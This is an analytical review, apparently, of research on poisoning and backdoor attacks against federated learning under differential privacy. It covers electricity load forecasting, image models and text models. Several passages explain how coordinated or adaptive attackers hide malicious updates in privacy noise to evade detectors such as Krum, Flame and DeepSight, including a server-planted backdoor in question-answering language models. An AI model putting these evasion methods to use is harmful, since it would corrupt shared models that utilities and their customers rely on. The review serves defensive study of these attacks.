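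The formula for this detector may explain the false alarms. Zhou and colleagues' version flags updates whose accuracy is lower than that of the others. Forecasting has no simple accuracy score, so Hossain and colleagues used the loss instead, but a low loss, unlike a low accuracy, is good. As printed in both versions of the paper, the formula flags an update when its loss is *lower* than that of the average of the others, which would penalise the better models. This may be only a misprint, but the high rate of false alarms is what one would expect if the code worked the same way.

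The norm detector raises a different question, about the amount of noise. For a client's update u and the average a of the other updates, its score is

‖u − a‖² / ‖a‖²

and the detector flags the client if the score exceeds a threshold of 1 or, in the looser setting, 3. Suppose the honest clients all have the same true update and differ only in their noise. An honest client then passes the threshold of 1 only if its noise is no longer than the true update. At ε = 0.7 and δ = 0.001, however, the classical formula gives a standard deviation of about 5.4C for each parameter, while the entire true update is at most C long. In a round with 30 honest clients, each would score about 30 and fail even the looser test.

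If a detector classifies 90% of clients correctly and 90% are honest, it must accept most honest clients. The simulated noise was therefore probably much weaker than ε = 0.7 requires, unless Hossain and colleagues measured accuracy differently or used another version of the detector. Weaker noise would also have hidden the attacker's updates less well than the noise in a real deployment at that ε.

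Hossain and colleagues did not make the most useful comparison, which would test whether privacy noise helps an attacker evade detection. This would require running the same attack against the same detectors at several noise levels, including none, and adjusting the thresholds to keep the false alarm rate constant. They varied ε in tests without a detector, and ran the three detectors only at ε = 0.7. Their results suggest that an adaptive attack often evades these detectors better than random updates do, but this might be equally true without privacy noise.

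### One house and no grid

The electricity data come from the UCI Machine Learning Repository's public dataset *Individual Household Electric Power Consumption*. It contains 2,075,259 readings, taken once a minute between December 2006 and November 2010 in a house in Sceaux, 7 kilometres from Paris. *DeSMP* does not explain how Hossain and colleagues assigned readings from this one house to 100 clients. If they divided the readings evenly, each client held about two weeks of the same household's consumption.

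In the larger simulations, an even split would give each of 1,000 clients about 35 hours of readings, and each of 10,000 clients about three and a half hours. Three and a half hours is too short to fill even one of the 24-hour training windows that Briggs and colleagues used for the London homes. The clients may instead have held overlapping or randomly drawn samples, but they would then resemble separate households even less.

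Using data from a single house also weakens the privacy guarantee for that household. If 100 clients each have ε = 0.7 and all hold data from the same household, the general bound for group privacy gives that household ε = 70, which is no meaningful protection. In a real federation with one meter per home, each client would be one household, so the client's guarantee would apply to the household directly.

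The effect of this on the attack results is less clear. Clients that share one household's habits should send similar updates, which makes an unusual one easier to find. Real homes differ more, so a malicious update might be harder to detect. Hossain and colleagues noted in 2021 that when clients hold similar data, the attacker needs a larger γ or a smaller ε to do the same damage. Both points suggest that a real federation could be more vulnerable than the simulated one.

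But using data from a single house could also exaggerate the effect of privacy noise. When honest clients have nearly identical data, the noise causes almost all the variation between their updates, so the detector has to widen its threshold. Data from real homes varies more, which already requires a wider threshold, so the same noise might widen it by less. The 2025 paper leaves tests on clients with differing data to future work.

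The 2022 and 2025 papers discuss critical infrastructure, but neither simulates a power grid. Both measure harm by the model's validation loss, a squared error that does not show whether the forecasts were too high or too low. A supplier would need to know whether the errors cancel out across homes or push the total in one direction, which a test on one house cannot show. Such a test also cannot show whether reserves would cover the error or whether an operator would notice it before acting on the forecast.

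### What the 2025 study adds

The journal version adds a test of Krum, a robust aggregation rule that selects the one update closest to its neighbours instead of averaging them all. About 6.7% of the clients were malicious, or two in a round of 30. Hossain and colleagues found that Krum reduced the difference in loss between training with and without the attack. However, the loss rose in both cases, especially with stronger privacy, because Krum also discarded useful noisy updates from honest clients.

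A utility deciding whether to use Krum would care more about the total loss than about the difference, because a defence that makes every forecast worse could do more harm than an occasional attack. This test also comes closest to the missing comparison, since it covers several values of ε with a defence in place. But the results do not show how often Krum, a rule for combining updates, selected a malicious one.

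Hossain and colleagues also test their own defence, which uses reinforcement learning to choose ε. They trained it on losses from earlier simulations of α-MPELM, so the quality of its choice depends on how well those simulations represent a real attack.

### Tests by other groups

No other group appears to have repeated these experiments on electricity data. The closest independent test of the general claim is the study by Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues described above. They used network traffic and handwritten digits, and found that noise weakened detection but did not prevent it. Other researchers have poisoned federated load forecasts, but with different attacks and often without privacy noise.

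Husnoo and colleagues tested privacy noise and poisoning together, using half-hourly readings from 300 customers of Ausgrid, an Australian electricity distributor. They trained on data from 210 of these customers. Each client sends only the sign of each entry in its update, plus or minus one, with Gaussian noise added. It encrypts these values so that the control centre can add them up without reading them. In effect, the clients vote on whether each parameter should go up or down.

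Without an attack, the average forecast error was 9.7% for both this scheme and ordinary federated training. The next table shows the results when some of the ten clients trained on false data or sent false updates.

| Malicious clients | Ordinary training, false data | Ordinary training, false updates | Noisy signs, false data | Noisy signs, false updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.2% | 20.1% | 10.1% | 9.9% |
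| 20% | 25.7% | 27.1% | 12.2% | 10.8% |
| 30% | 38.9% | 42.2% | 17.3% | 14.1% |

When one client in ten was malicious, the error roughly doubled under ordinary training but barely changed under the noisy-sign scheme. With three in ten, the scheme's error also rose considerably. The theoretical guarantee against false updates holds only when fewer than a quarter of the clients are malicious, so it does not cover this case.

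The scheme both reduces updates to signs and adds noise, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either. The signs probably provide most of the protection. They limit each client to one vote per parameter, so three attackers cannot outvote seven honest clients who agree. Clipping similarly limited each client's influence in the tests by Naseri and colleagues.

The noise also seems to have been weak. For a model with 10,000 parameters, each client's signs form a vector of Euclidean length 100. Protecting that vector at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 would require noise with a standard deviation of at least 484 in each parameter's vote total. Ten honest votes add up to at most 10, so they would barely influence the result. Yet the scheme converged after 40 rounds, compared with 47 for ordinary training, and was just as accurate.

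An attacker could also ignore the voting rules. Because the control centre adds the values while they are encrypted, it cannot tell a noisy vote of about 1 from a value of 1,000, so one client could outvote all the others. Preventing this would require a cryptographic proof that each value is within the permitted range, or some other check on the client. The attacks that Hossain and colleagues study raise the same problem, because the server relies on the clients to add the right noise.

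In *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Learning for Residential Short-Term Load Forecasting*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2024) do without a central server. Random groups of clients train together and combine their updates with secure aggregation. Dong, Wang and colleagues argue that random selection makes the system robust to poisoning, because malicious clients take part less often and their effect does not accumulate. They state that they do not analyse differential privacy.

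Selecting clients at random for each round does not necessarily reduce a malicious client's expected total effect. Suppose each round uses ten of 100 clients. A malicious client takes part in a tenth of the rounds, but its update then counts for a tenth of the average instead of a hundredth. If it pushes in the same direction each time, its expected total effect is the same as if all 100 clients had trained in every round. Random selection can still interrupt an attack that needs several consecutive rounds, and honest clients may undo some of the damage between the rounds the malicious client joins.

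The most recent of these studies suggests that random attacks are a weak standard of comparison. In *Towards secure federated learning for energy forecasting under adversarial attacks*, Sievers, Kumbhani and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to alter a client's energy data, within a fixed limit, to maximize the forecast error. Poisoning raised the shared model's error by up to 131%, more than doubling it. They also built backdoors that distorted forecasts only at chosen hours, which raised local errors by up to 48%. In both cases, the trained alterations consistently did more damage than random ones of the same maximum size.

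In their review of earlier work on federated energy forecasting, Sievers and colleagues list studies of differential privacy separately from studies of attacks. None of the defences they test relies on privacy noise, so their results cannot show whether such noise would hide or weaken the attack. The results suggest that a fixed shift in every parameter, as in *DeSMP*, is a crude way to damage a forecast. An attacker who learned which changes mattered most could probably do the same harm with a smaller shift, which would also be harder to detect.

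## Attacks tested on image and text models

None of the electricity studies ran the same attack against the same detectors at different noise levels. Tests on image and text models have come closer to that comparison, but none of them uses data from power, water or other infrastructure. Most of the models classify handwritten digits, photographs or tweets, so the results apply to demand forecasts only by analogy.

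### Adding the noise or leaving it out

Li and colleagues compared two simple ways to plant a backdoor under local noise with sample-level privacy. In the first, malicious clients train on poisoned data but clip and add noise as instructed, perhaps because the attacker cannot change the privacy software on the device. In the second, the attacker controls the whole device and sends the poisoned update without noise. They also built a coordinated attack, RING, in which each malicious update resembles an honest client's noisy update, but averaging the updates leaves the backdoor almost intact.

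The simulations had 120 clients. Thirty took part in each round, and six of those were malicious. Half of each malicious client's images carried an 8-by-8-pixel white square and a false label. The table shows the attack success rate on MNIST digits at ε = 1, with digits unevenly distributed across clients.

| Defence | What it examines | Noise added | Noise left out | Coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
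| None | – | 77% | 100% | 99% |
| DeepSight | How each client's model behaves | 84% | 13% | 99% |
| Flame | Angles between updates | 65% | 13% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | Distances between updates | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| FreqFed | Main frequencies in each update | 61% | 100% | 100% |
| MESAS | Six statistics, including distances and angles | 71% | 96% | 99% |
| FLShield | Other clients' votes on each model | 91% | 48% | 99% |

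Without a filter, the backdoor was more successful when the attackers left out the noise. But leaving it out made the malicious updates much easier for some filters to detect. DeepSight accepted only 4% of them and Flame 2%. When the attackers added noise, DeepSight accepted every update, malicious or honest, and Flame accepted 41% of the malicious updates and 56% of the honest ones.

The FLShield results provide little information about backdoors because the model's accuracy with FLShield fell to about 11% under both simple attacks. A model would get the same score by labelling every MNIST test image as a 1.

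Li and colleagues explain the difference by measuring the distance and angle between pairs of updates. Without privacy noise, the malicious updates lay close together, pointed in nearly the same direction and were separate from the honest ones. With noise in every update, the two updates in any pair were far apart and almost perpendicular, whether they were malicious or honest.

If each client holds an equal share of the 60,000 training images, it has 500, and their settings imply that the noise in one training step at ε = 1 has a standard deviation of about 0.09C per parameter. A client takes five steps per round, so in a network with 100,000 parameters the combined noise has a norm of about 64C. The sum of the gradients has a norm of at most 5C, ignoring momentum, which carries part of each step into the next.

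Two clients with identical gradients of that maximum length would therefore send updates about 90C apart, compared with about 91C if their gradients pointed in opposite directions. The cosine of the angle between the updates from identical gradients would be about 0.006 instead of 1, and chance typically moves it by 0.003 in either direction, so a filter would have very little signal to use.

Leaving out the noise is risky for attackers only if the server uses a suitable filter. Their updates remain close to one another, so a filter that looks for tight clusters can find them. Multi-Krum instead favours these updates, because it keeps those with the smallest distances to others. In the example, a noise-free update is about 64C from an honest one, but honest updates are about 90C from each other, so the malicious ones look the most typical. Multi-Krum kept 98% of the malicious updates and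 only 42% of the honest ones, which raised the attackers' share from 20% of all updates to about 37% of the accepted ones. FreqFed had the same problem.

### How often the coordinated attack succeeds

The main tests used the handwritten digits in MNIST, two sets of photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and the Sentiment-140 collection of tweets. The privacy parameter ε was 5 for the digits and tweets. It was 20 for the photographs because stricter privacy (a lower ε) would have made the models too inaccurate. Against the six defences, the coordinated attack succeeded 90.3% of the time on average, compared with 57.5% for attackers who added the privacy noise and 51.9% for those who left it out.

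These averages combine very different results. On MNIST at ε = 5, attackers who left out the noise succeeded 100% of the time against FreqFed and 11% against DeepSight. An operator would choose a defence that works, so the coordinated attack matters more. It succeeded at least 98% of the time against each of the six defences on MNIST.

Of the three datasets with detailed published results, MNIST is also the only one on which the models were clearly usable, with around 90% accuracy in most tests. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, accuracy without a filter was roughly 27% to 36%. On the tweets it was mostly between 55% and 65%, where guessing would give about 50%. The privacy noise also barely weakened the backdoor on the tweets. Without a filter, attackers who added the noise still succeeded 99% of the time at ε = 1, so coordination could hardly increase their success rate.

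The coordinated attack failed in several settings. When only two clients colluded in a round, their updates formed a recognisable geometric pattern. MESAS then limited the attack's success rate to 4% on MNIST, and Flame limited it to 25% on the tweets. With four colluding clients, the success rates rose to 93% and 95%, respectively.

At ε = 10 on MNIST, the noise was too weak to hide the coordinated attack from Multi-Krum, Flame and FreqFed, which each reduced its success to between 11% and 14%. Flame also stopped both simple attacks at this setting, while accuracy stayed between 89% and 92%. An operator with similar data might therefore be safer with weaker privacy and Flame than with stronger privacy and any of the six defences. But ε = 10 is a very loose privacy guarantee, and on the tweets the coordinated attack got past Flame almost every time at the same ε.

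Lowering the clipping bound from 10 to 1 had a similar effect on MNIST. Attack success was between 17% and 19% against the same three filters, but accuracy under those filters fell to between 59% and 67%. The change reduces the noise tenfold. If most gradients were already much shorter than 10, it shortens them by a smaller factor, so differences between clients become easier to see.

At the other extreme, ε = 0.5 made the model too inaccurate to be useful. The attack success rate on MNIST usually stayed above 90%, but accuracy under the coordinated attack was only 11% to 22%. A model that gives the same answer to nearly every image can have a high attack success rate without having learned a backdoor.

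Most of the tests also included the attackers in every round. When Li and colleagues instead selected 30 of the 120 clients at random and made 5% of all clients malicious, only about half the rounds included two or more malicious clients. The attack's success rate then ranged from 21% to 72% on MNIST and from 54% to 85% on CIFAR-10, depending on the defence. With 20% malicious clients, it exceeded 97% in every test. A consortium of utilities that all train in every round would not have the protection of random selection.

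An attack's success also depends on the type of backdoor. In a distributed backdoor, each malicious client plants a different part of the trigger. On MNIST at ε = 1 with no filter, coordination raised this attack's success only from 22% to 33%. With Multi-Krum filtering, its success rose to 89%.

### Countermeasures and their costs

Li and colleagues added a second layer of noise at the server, on top of the clients' own. This tightened the central privacy guarantee from almost no privacy (ε is printed as roughly 3.872, but apparently should be 3,872) to ε ≈ 4.3. The coordinated attack's success on MNIST fell from 99.91% to 42.45%, but accuracy fell from 88.24% to 11.18%, which made the model useless. Honest updates carry both layers of noise, while only the server's layer has much effect on the attackers' combined contribution.

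Central noise does not always reduce accuracy this much. Naseri and colleagues kept 78% accuracy on digits at a central ε of 3, without local noise. They also selected only 1% of their clients per round, compared with a quarter here, so they needed less noise for the same ε.

Larger text models may tolerate very little noise. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) tests federated question-answering language models with a backdoor planted by the server instead of a client. Training stayed stable only when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.0001 times the clipping bound, and the backdoor survived this noise. By the formula for Gaussian noise, the mean privacy loss is about 50 million per round, so there is no meaningful privacy guarantee. The paper treats this setting as a light disturbance, not a practical privacy defence.

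Li and colleagues tested discarding some updates at random, which should disrupt the coordination, but it reduced accuracy more than it reduced the attack's success. They also considered a strict deadline, because colluding clients need time to communicate. In their example, an honest client needs about 5.9 seconds to train and exchange a 44.8-megabyte model over a fast connection, and a colluding client needs about 6.7 seconds. A deadline near 6 seconds would separate them only if all clients had the same hardware and network speed. The times for meters of different ages on different networks would vary by much more than 0.8 seconds.

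Multi-Krum, Flame and FreqFed often kept more malicious updates than honest ones, so another option might be for the server to reverse their decisions. But the pattern disappeared when the clients' data followed a different distribution. On the tweets, Flame favoured the coordinated attackers under one way of dividing the data and detected them under another.

Li and colleagues point out that central differential privacy alone would give their attack no noise to imitate. They did not test local noise strong enough to protect a client's entire contribution. Such noise would hide the attack better, but with 120 clients it would probably also remove most of the model's accuracy.

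### Attacks on the model's overall accuracy

The idea of using differential privacy to hide poisoning predates this work. Besides the attacks by Hossain and colleagues, *DP-Poison*, published by the ACM in 2024, describes poisoning a federated model this way.

Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested untargeted attacks in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*. They simulated 20 clients with fairly similar data, two of them malicious by default. In the basic attack, a malicious client trains its model in reverse, increasing its errors. A stronger version also scales up the malicious updates, based on the number of clients, to pull the average towards a chosen bad model, much as in model replacement.

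The table gives the shared model's error rate when clients use DP-SGD and the server has no filter. All three datasets have ten classes, so an error of 90% is no better than guessing.

| Dataset | ε | No attack | Random updates | Reversed, noise added | Reversed, noise left out | Scaled, noise added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 13 | 5% | 31% | 85% | 89% | 89% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 13 | 22% | 40% | 56% | 55% | 90% |
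| CIFAR-10 (larger network) | 85 | 37% | 54% | 61% | 90% | 90% |

Two malicious clients could thus ruin the model even when they added the noise. However, a client that follows the protocol can do less damage than the last column suggests, because the attackers scale up their updates after adding the noise. A scaled update should be much longer than an honest one, but the server did not check for that.

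Filters stopped most of the simple attacks. On Fashion-MNIST with 15% malicious clients, Multi-Krum kept the error rate between 22% and 31% in all four versions of the attack on DP-SGD. Wang and colleagues then designed an adaptive attack that keeps malicious updates within the range each filter accepts. Against Multi-Krum, this attack raised the error rate above 60% with 15% malicious clients and to nearly 80% with 20%. Against the trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging, it raised the error rate to 90% on MNIST with 15% malicious clients.

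The adaptive attacker reads every honest client's noisy update before sending its own. Wang and colleagues assume that it intercepts these updates on their way to the server. Properly encrypted connections would prevent this, so the adaptive results apply to a badly secured network or an attacker that has also gained access to the server. The attacker does not need to break the privacy guarantee, because it works from the noisy updates and never sees the honest clients' data.

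LDP-FL, one of the three protocols tested, limits attackers more than DP-SGD does. Each client randomly replaces every parameter with one of two permitted values, so a malicious client cannot send an extreme value. With the Multi-Krum filter, attackers had to control 20% to 25% of the clients to do serious damage on the two simpler datasets. Without a filter, however, two malicious clients that followed the randomising step raised the error on MNIST from 11% to at least 64%.

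Wang and colleagues also varied the noise while keeping the share of malicious clients fixed. At ε = 0.75, compromising 5% to 10% of the clients was enough for a highly effective attack on DP-SGD, even with robust aggregation. They conclude that stronger privacy makes the model easier to poison. Some of the extra error probably comes from the noise itself, which would also worsen a model trained without malicious clients.

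LDP-FL reportedly has an abrupt threshold, with training working at ε = 0.674 and failing at 0.673. The noise is only about 0.1% greater at the lower value. Such a small change is unlikely to ruin a model by itself, so chance differences between training runs may explain the result.

### Why other tests found that noise protects

The studies attack different systems, and ε has a different meaning in some of them.

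| Study | Attacker's goal | ε | Malicious clients | Attacker's access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naseri and colleagues, main digit test | Backdoor | 3 to 7.5 local, 3 to 8 central | 1 of 24 per round | One client, which follows the privacy rules |
| Li and colleagues, main tests | Backdoor | 5 local, 20 for photographs | 6 of 30 per round | Full control of several clients that can coordinate, no knowledge of the defence |
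| Wang and colleagues, DP-SGD | Lower accuracy | 13 local, 85 for photographs | 2 of 20, more against filters | From its own clients only to every honest update |

Wang and colleagues used ε between 0.75 and 2.5 for LDP-FL, but in their formula ε covers one parameter at a time, so these values aren't directly comparable with the 13 to 85 in the table. By simple composition, a model with 10,000 parameters could use up 10,000 times as much in a single update, unless other measures hide which parameters came from the same client. This would explain why LDP-FL had an error of 22% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2.5, while DP-SGD had an error of 37% at ε = 85.

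In the backdoor studies, noise weakens attackers who add it, but by different amounts. The number of attackers explains much of the difference. On MNIST at ε = 5 without a filter, Li and colleagues found that attackers who added the noise succeeded 41% of the time with two malicious clients in a round, 82% with four and 97% with six. In the main test by Naseri and colleagues, which had only one attacker per round, local noise at ε = 3 cut success to 10%. Their trigger was also a single pixel, which is probably harder to learn through noise than the 64-pixel square Li and colleagues used.

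Noise protected less well against more attackers in their own tests too. When 30 of 100 clients were malicious and every client added local noise, backdoor success on the digits fell from 97% only as far as 35%, and ordinary accuracy fell from about 96% to 70%. In a test on Reddit comments, local noise at ε = 1.7 reduced the success of three backdoor sentences from about 80% to between 43% and 55%.

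These figures apply only when the attackers also add the noise, and the backdoors worked better when only honest clients did. The main finding of Naseri and colleagues, that differential privacy improves robustness, therefore holds for local noise only if something forces malicious clients to add it. Their results for central noise do not depend on the attackers' cooperation. They did not combine the noise with filters that inspect individual updates, so they could not observe the loss of detection that Li and colleagues measured.

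The attacker's goal explains much of the remaining disagreement. Noise makes it harder for a model to learn anything. This hinders an attacker who wants to plant a backdoor, because the model has to learn a specific behavior, but it helps an untargeted attacker, who only has to stop the model from learning. The same amount of local noise can therefore protect a theft detector against a hidden trigger and make a load forecast easier to ruin.

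## Why robust aggregation struggles with noisy updates

Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, which fail to stop several of these attacks, are robust aggregation rules. Such rules combine client updates and are meant to tolerate a minority of arbitrary ones. They work when honest updates resemble each other, but local privacy noise makes honest updates differ, and the problem grows with the size of the model. It is much milder when clients trust the server to add the noise.

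### Three rules and five updates

The coordinate-wise median sets each parameter to the middle value of those the clients sent. For each parameter, the trimmed mean drops the f highest and f lowest values and averages the rest, where f is the number of malicious clients the operator wants to tolerate.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced in 2017, compares whole updates. *Spectral Sentinel* (2025) describes it as selecting the update closest to n − f − 2 others, where n is the number of clients. To find that update, the server adds up the squared distances from each update to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and keeps only the one with the lowest total. Multi-Krum keeps several low-scoring updates and averages them.

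Suppose a model has two parameters. Four honest clients send (1.0, 2.0), (1.2, 1.9), (0.8, 2.2) and (1.1, 2.3), and a malicious one sends (−9, 12). With f = 1, Krum scores each update by adding the squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. The first update has the lowest score, 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.13, and the malicious update scores 388.

Now suppose the honest clients add noise with a standard deviation of 10, and their updates become (8.0, −10.0), (−12.8, 4.9), (2.8, 11.2) and (12.1, −2.7). The attacker sends the same update as before.

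| Rule | Result without noise | Result with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the honest updates | (1.03, 2.10) | (2.53, 0.85) |
| Average of all five | (−0.98, 4.08) | (0.22, 3.08) |
| Median | (1.00, 2.20) | (2.80, 4.90) |
| Trimmed mean | (0.97, 2.17) | (0.60, 4.47) |
| Krum | (1.00, 2.00) | (−9.00, 12.00) |

All three rules stay close to the honest average without noise. Adding noise leaves the malicious update with the closest neighbours, so Krum selects it. With other random draws of the noise, Krum would select an honest client's update, but the result would still be mostly noise.

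The attacker could not have done much better against the noiseless median, because the median of the first parameter stays between 1.0 and 1.1, the two middle honest values, whatever the attacker sends. The spread of the honest updates therefore limits the attacker's influence, and both noise and real differences between clients increase that spread. *SpectralKrum* (2025) notes that Krum's guarantees assume tightly clustered honest updates, which clients with different data do not produce.

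Small consortia have fewer robust aggregation rules to choose from. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) points out that with four clients, the median is the same as a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values. Krum's guarantee requires at least 2f + 3 clients to tolerate f attackers, so a server with four clients can run Krum but would need a fifth for the guarantee to cover one attacker.

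### What happens in 10,000 dimensions

In the running example of 100 clients and 10,000 parameters, client-level privacy at ε = 1 required local noise with σ = 4.84C. This noise has a norm of about 484C in one update and 48C in the average. Krum keeps only one update, so all 484C of noise enters the model even without an attack.

The median lets noise partly cancel and is only about 25% noisier than the average, but it gives little protection against attackers who imitate the noise. Suppose ten of the 100 clients draw ordinary noise and then agree on the sign of every entry. Honest entries are almost equally likely to be positive or negative, so the ten matching entries shift the median of each parameter by about 0.11σ. Over 10,000 parameters, the total shift in the attackers' direction is about 55C. The same attack would shift a plain average by only 39C, so the median does worse here than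 no defence. It still helps against much larger entries, which would give an attacker unlimited influence over an average.

Such attackers need some coordination, as in the backdoor attack by Li and colleagues that passed Multi-Krum.

### The condition on batch size

Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, worked out how much noise these rules can tolerate. They call a rule Byzantine-resilient if its result points, on average, in roughly the same direction as the true gradient and does not vary too wildly. The known proofs of this property require honest gradients to lie close together:

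√(E‖g − ḡ‖²) / ‖ḡ‖ ≤ K

Here g is one honest client's gradient, ḡ is the true gradient, E is the average over random draws, and K depends on the rule and the number of attackers. Guerraoui and colleagues focus on minimum-diameter averaging (MDA), which averages the n − f updates that lie closest together. Its K is (n − f)/(√8 · f), one of the largest known. With 10 malicious clients out of 100, K is about 3.2, so the typical distance between an honest gradient and the true gradient can be up to 3.2 times the true gradient's length. With 5 out of 11, K is only 0.42.

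Now suppose each client averages the clipped gradients of b records and adds noise to protect any one of them. Replacing a record can move the average by up to 2C/b, so the noise in each parameter needs a standard deviation of

σ = 2C · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / (bε)

Since this noise is about σ√d long over d parameters and the true gradient is at most C long, the closeness condition can hold only if

b ≥ 2√(2 ln(1.25/δ)) · √d / (εK)

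The batch size must therefore grow with the square root of the number of parameters, or the rule will tolerate a smaller share of attackers. The table gives the largest share for which MDA could meet the condition at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. It assumes the most favourable case, in which the true gradient has the maximum length that clipping allows.

| Records per batch | 10,000 parameters | 1 million | 25.6 million |
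|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5% | 0.4% | 0.07% |
| 1,000 | 27% | 3.5% | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | any minority | 27% | 6.7% |

The last column is the size of ResNet-50, an image network. Guerraoui and colleagues state that it would need batches of more than 5,000, which they consider impractical. That figure is √d without the constants. With them, tolerating 10% malicious clients at ε = 1 would take a batch of about 15,000 records. For Krum and the median, the batch has to grow with √(nd), so adding clients makes the condition harder to meet.

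A small load-forecasting model with 10,000 parameters could do better. With 10% malicious clients, a batch of about 305 records is enough, and a meter that produces one training example an hour would collect them in 13 days. But this privacy guarantee protects only single records. Under client-level privacy, a larger batch doesn't help, because all of a client's records can change at once. The noise is then at least 484 times as long as the true update, while K is still 3.2.

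The privacy budget in these formulas also covers only one training step. For strongly convex problems, where the error has a single minimum and rises steeply around it, Guerraoui and colleagues give an error after T steps proportional to d · ln(1/δ)/(Tb²ε²). If the total budget is fixed, ε per step has to shrink roughly as 1/√T, which cancels the T in the formula, so further training stops reducing the error.

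The closeness condition is sufficient for robustness but may not be necessary, so a rule that fails it has no proof of robustness but might still work. Guerraoui and colleagues tested MDA on a phishing-detection model with only 69 parameters, trained by 11 clients, five of them malicious. With batches of 50 records, training worked under either the noise or an attack, but not both. With batches of 500, it worked under both, although 10 records were enough when there was neither. The condition predicts this fairly well, since at the δ they used it requires batches of at least 207 records for ε = 1 and more for stronger privacy.

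### The three-way trade-off

These results concern existing rules, and a better one might avoid the problem. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, looked for the lowest error that any algorithm could achieve. They assume a server that runs the training correctly but tries to learn about the clients' data, so each client adds its own noise. Privacy covers single records, and each client holds m of them. Apart from constants and logarithms, the error is at least

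d/(ε²nm²) + (f/n) · 1/(ε²m²) + (f/n) · G²

- The cost of privacy alone is d/(ε²nm²). It grows with the model and falls as more clients join. Doubling the records per client cuts it to a quarter.
- The extra cost of having privacy and robustness together is (f/n) · 1/(ε²m²).
- The cost of robustness alone is (f/n) · G², where G measures how much the honest clients' gradients differ. Neither weaker privacy nor more records per client reduces it, because an attacker can always imitate an honest client with unusual data.

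The extra error is only f/d times the error from privacy alone, where f is the number of attackers and d is the number of parameters. With ten attackers and 10,000 parameters, it adds 0.1% to that error. The severe conflict that Guerraoui and colleagues found therefore comes largely from the aggregation rules and the strict closeness condition.

Allouah and colleagues also designed a rule, SMEA, that comes within a logarithmic factor of this minimum for strongly convex problems. For every possible group of n − f updates, SMEA finds the direction in which the updates vary most. It then averages the group for which that variation is smallest. For the median, the best bound they could obtain multiplies the extra error by d. At that bound, the extra error in the example with ten attackers would be ten times the error from privacy alone, instead of a thousandth of it.

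SMEA is hard to use because of the number of groups it has to check. With ten utilities, two of them malicious, it checks 45 groups in each round. With a hundred clients, ten of them malicious, it checks about 17 trillion. SMEA could suit a small consortium with a small model, but it is infeasible for a fleet of meters.

The proof of the minimum also applies only when privacy is very strong. For 100 clients with 1,000 records each, ε must be below about 0.007. Allouah and colleagues note that a slightly weaker version of the result would not need this restriction.

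### Sending only signs

One way to limit attackers is to make every message coarser. In *Bridging Differential Privacy and Byzantine-Robustness via Model Aggregation*, Zhu and Ling (2022) have each client send only the signs of the differences between its own model and the shared one. The server treats each sign as a vote and moves the parameter by a fixed amount per vote, much as in the smart-meter scheme by Husnoo and colleagues. For privacy, clients either flip each sign with a fixed probability or add Gaussian noise before taking the sign. Clients don't need to trust the server with their data, only to count the votes correctly.

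In Zhu and Ling's error bound, the effects of the attackers and the noise add, whereas earlier analyses found that they multiply. They tested the method with 3 malicious clients out of 30 on MNIST digits and 2 out of 20 on CIFAR-10 photographs, with ε between 0.2 and 1.38, and it performed about as well as the same method without privacy. When clients held different data and the attackers all copied one honest client, the method still trained a usable model, while the geometric median, another robust rule, nearly failed.

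The privacy guarantee is much weaker than these values suggest. Zhu and Ling count ε per round, and their proof for flipped signs compares the probabilities of only a single sign. As with LDP-FL, the total ε across all parameters could be far larger. At ε = 0.2, it could reach 73,600 in one round for their CIFAR-10 network of 368,000 parameters.

Flipping signs also weakens honest votes. At ε = 0.2, as in the earlier randomised response example, each honest vote counts on average for a tenth of a vote sent without flipping. Even if all 27 honest clients in the MNIST test agreed, together they would have the weight of 2.7 votes, so three attackers who coordinated and did not flip their signs would outvote them on average. The main results do not cover this case, because the malicious clients sent random values or copied an honest client.

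### Averaging each client over many rounds

The other main approach uses the fact that noise cancels over time while a steady push does not. Gu, Li and Xiong (2023), in *DP-BREM*, which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, apply this to small federations of organisations such as hospitals. Each client sends its momentum, a running average of its gradients:

new momentum = (1 − β) · gradient + β · old momentum

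With β = 0.9, for example, independent variation between rounds shrinks to about 23% of its original size, while a constant bias keeps its full size. The server subtracts the previous shared momentum from each client's momentum, clips the difference to length C, and averages the results. It adds privacy noise only after clipping, so the noise does not obscure the individual updates.

Gu and colleagues compared DP-BREM with a version in which each client adds noise to its gradients. In their analysis, local noise multiplies the harm attackers do, while noise at the server only adds to it. Consistent with this, accuracy in their experiments fell sharply under local noise as the number of attackers grew, and DP-BREM usually lost the least. A median with privacy noise was inaccurate even without attackers, because it needs more noise than an average. For the values 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, changing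 one value by 1 moves the average by at most 0.2 but can move the median by 1. Zhu and Ling's method also did poorly without attackers, and on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, it did not converge even without privacy noise.

However, the clipping bound is hard to choose. The table gives DP-BREM's accuracy on FEMNIST, which has 62 classes, at ε = 4 under two attacks. In IPM, attackers send updates that differ strongly from honest ones, while in MTB they keep their updates similar to honest ones to avoid detection.

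| Attack | C = 0.5 | C = 1 | C = 2 | C = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.2% | 64.7% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| IPM, 10% malicious | 40.7% | 52.4% | 55.5% | 51.4% |
| IPM, 20% malicious | 6.0% | 30.5% | 43.6% | 39.2% |
| MTB, 10% malicious | 59.1% | 60.5% | 53.5% | 54.5% |
| MTB, 20% malicious | 55.4% | 53.7% | 47.7% | 42.6% |

The tightest bound works best when 20% of clients are malicious and use MTB, but it does very badly when the same share use IPM. An operator has to set C without knowing which attack to expect, and accuracy measured without an attack barely helps with that choice.

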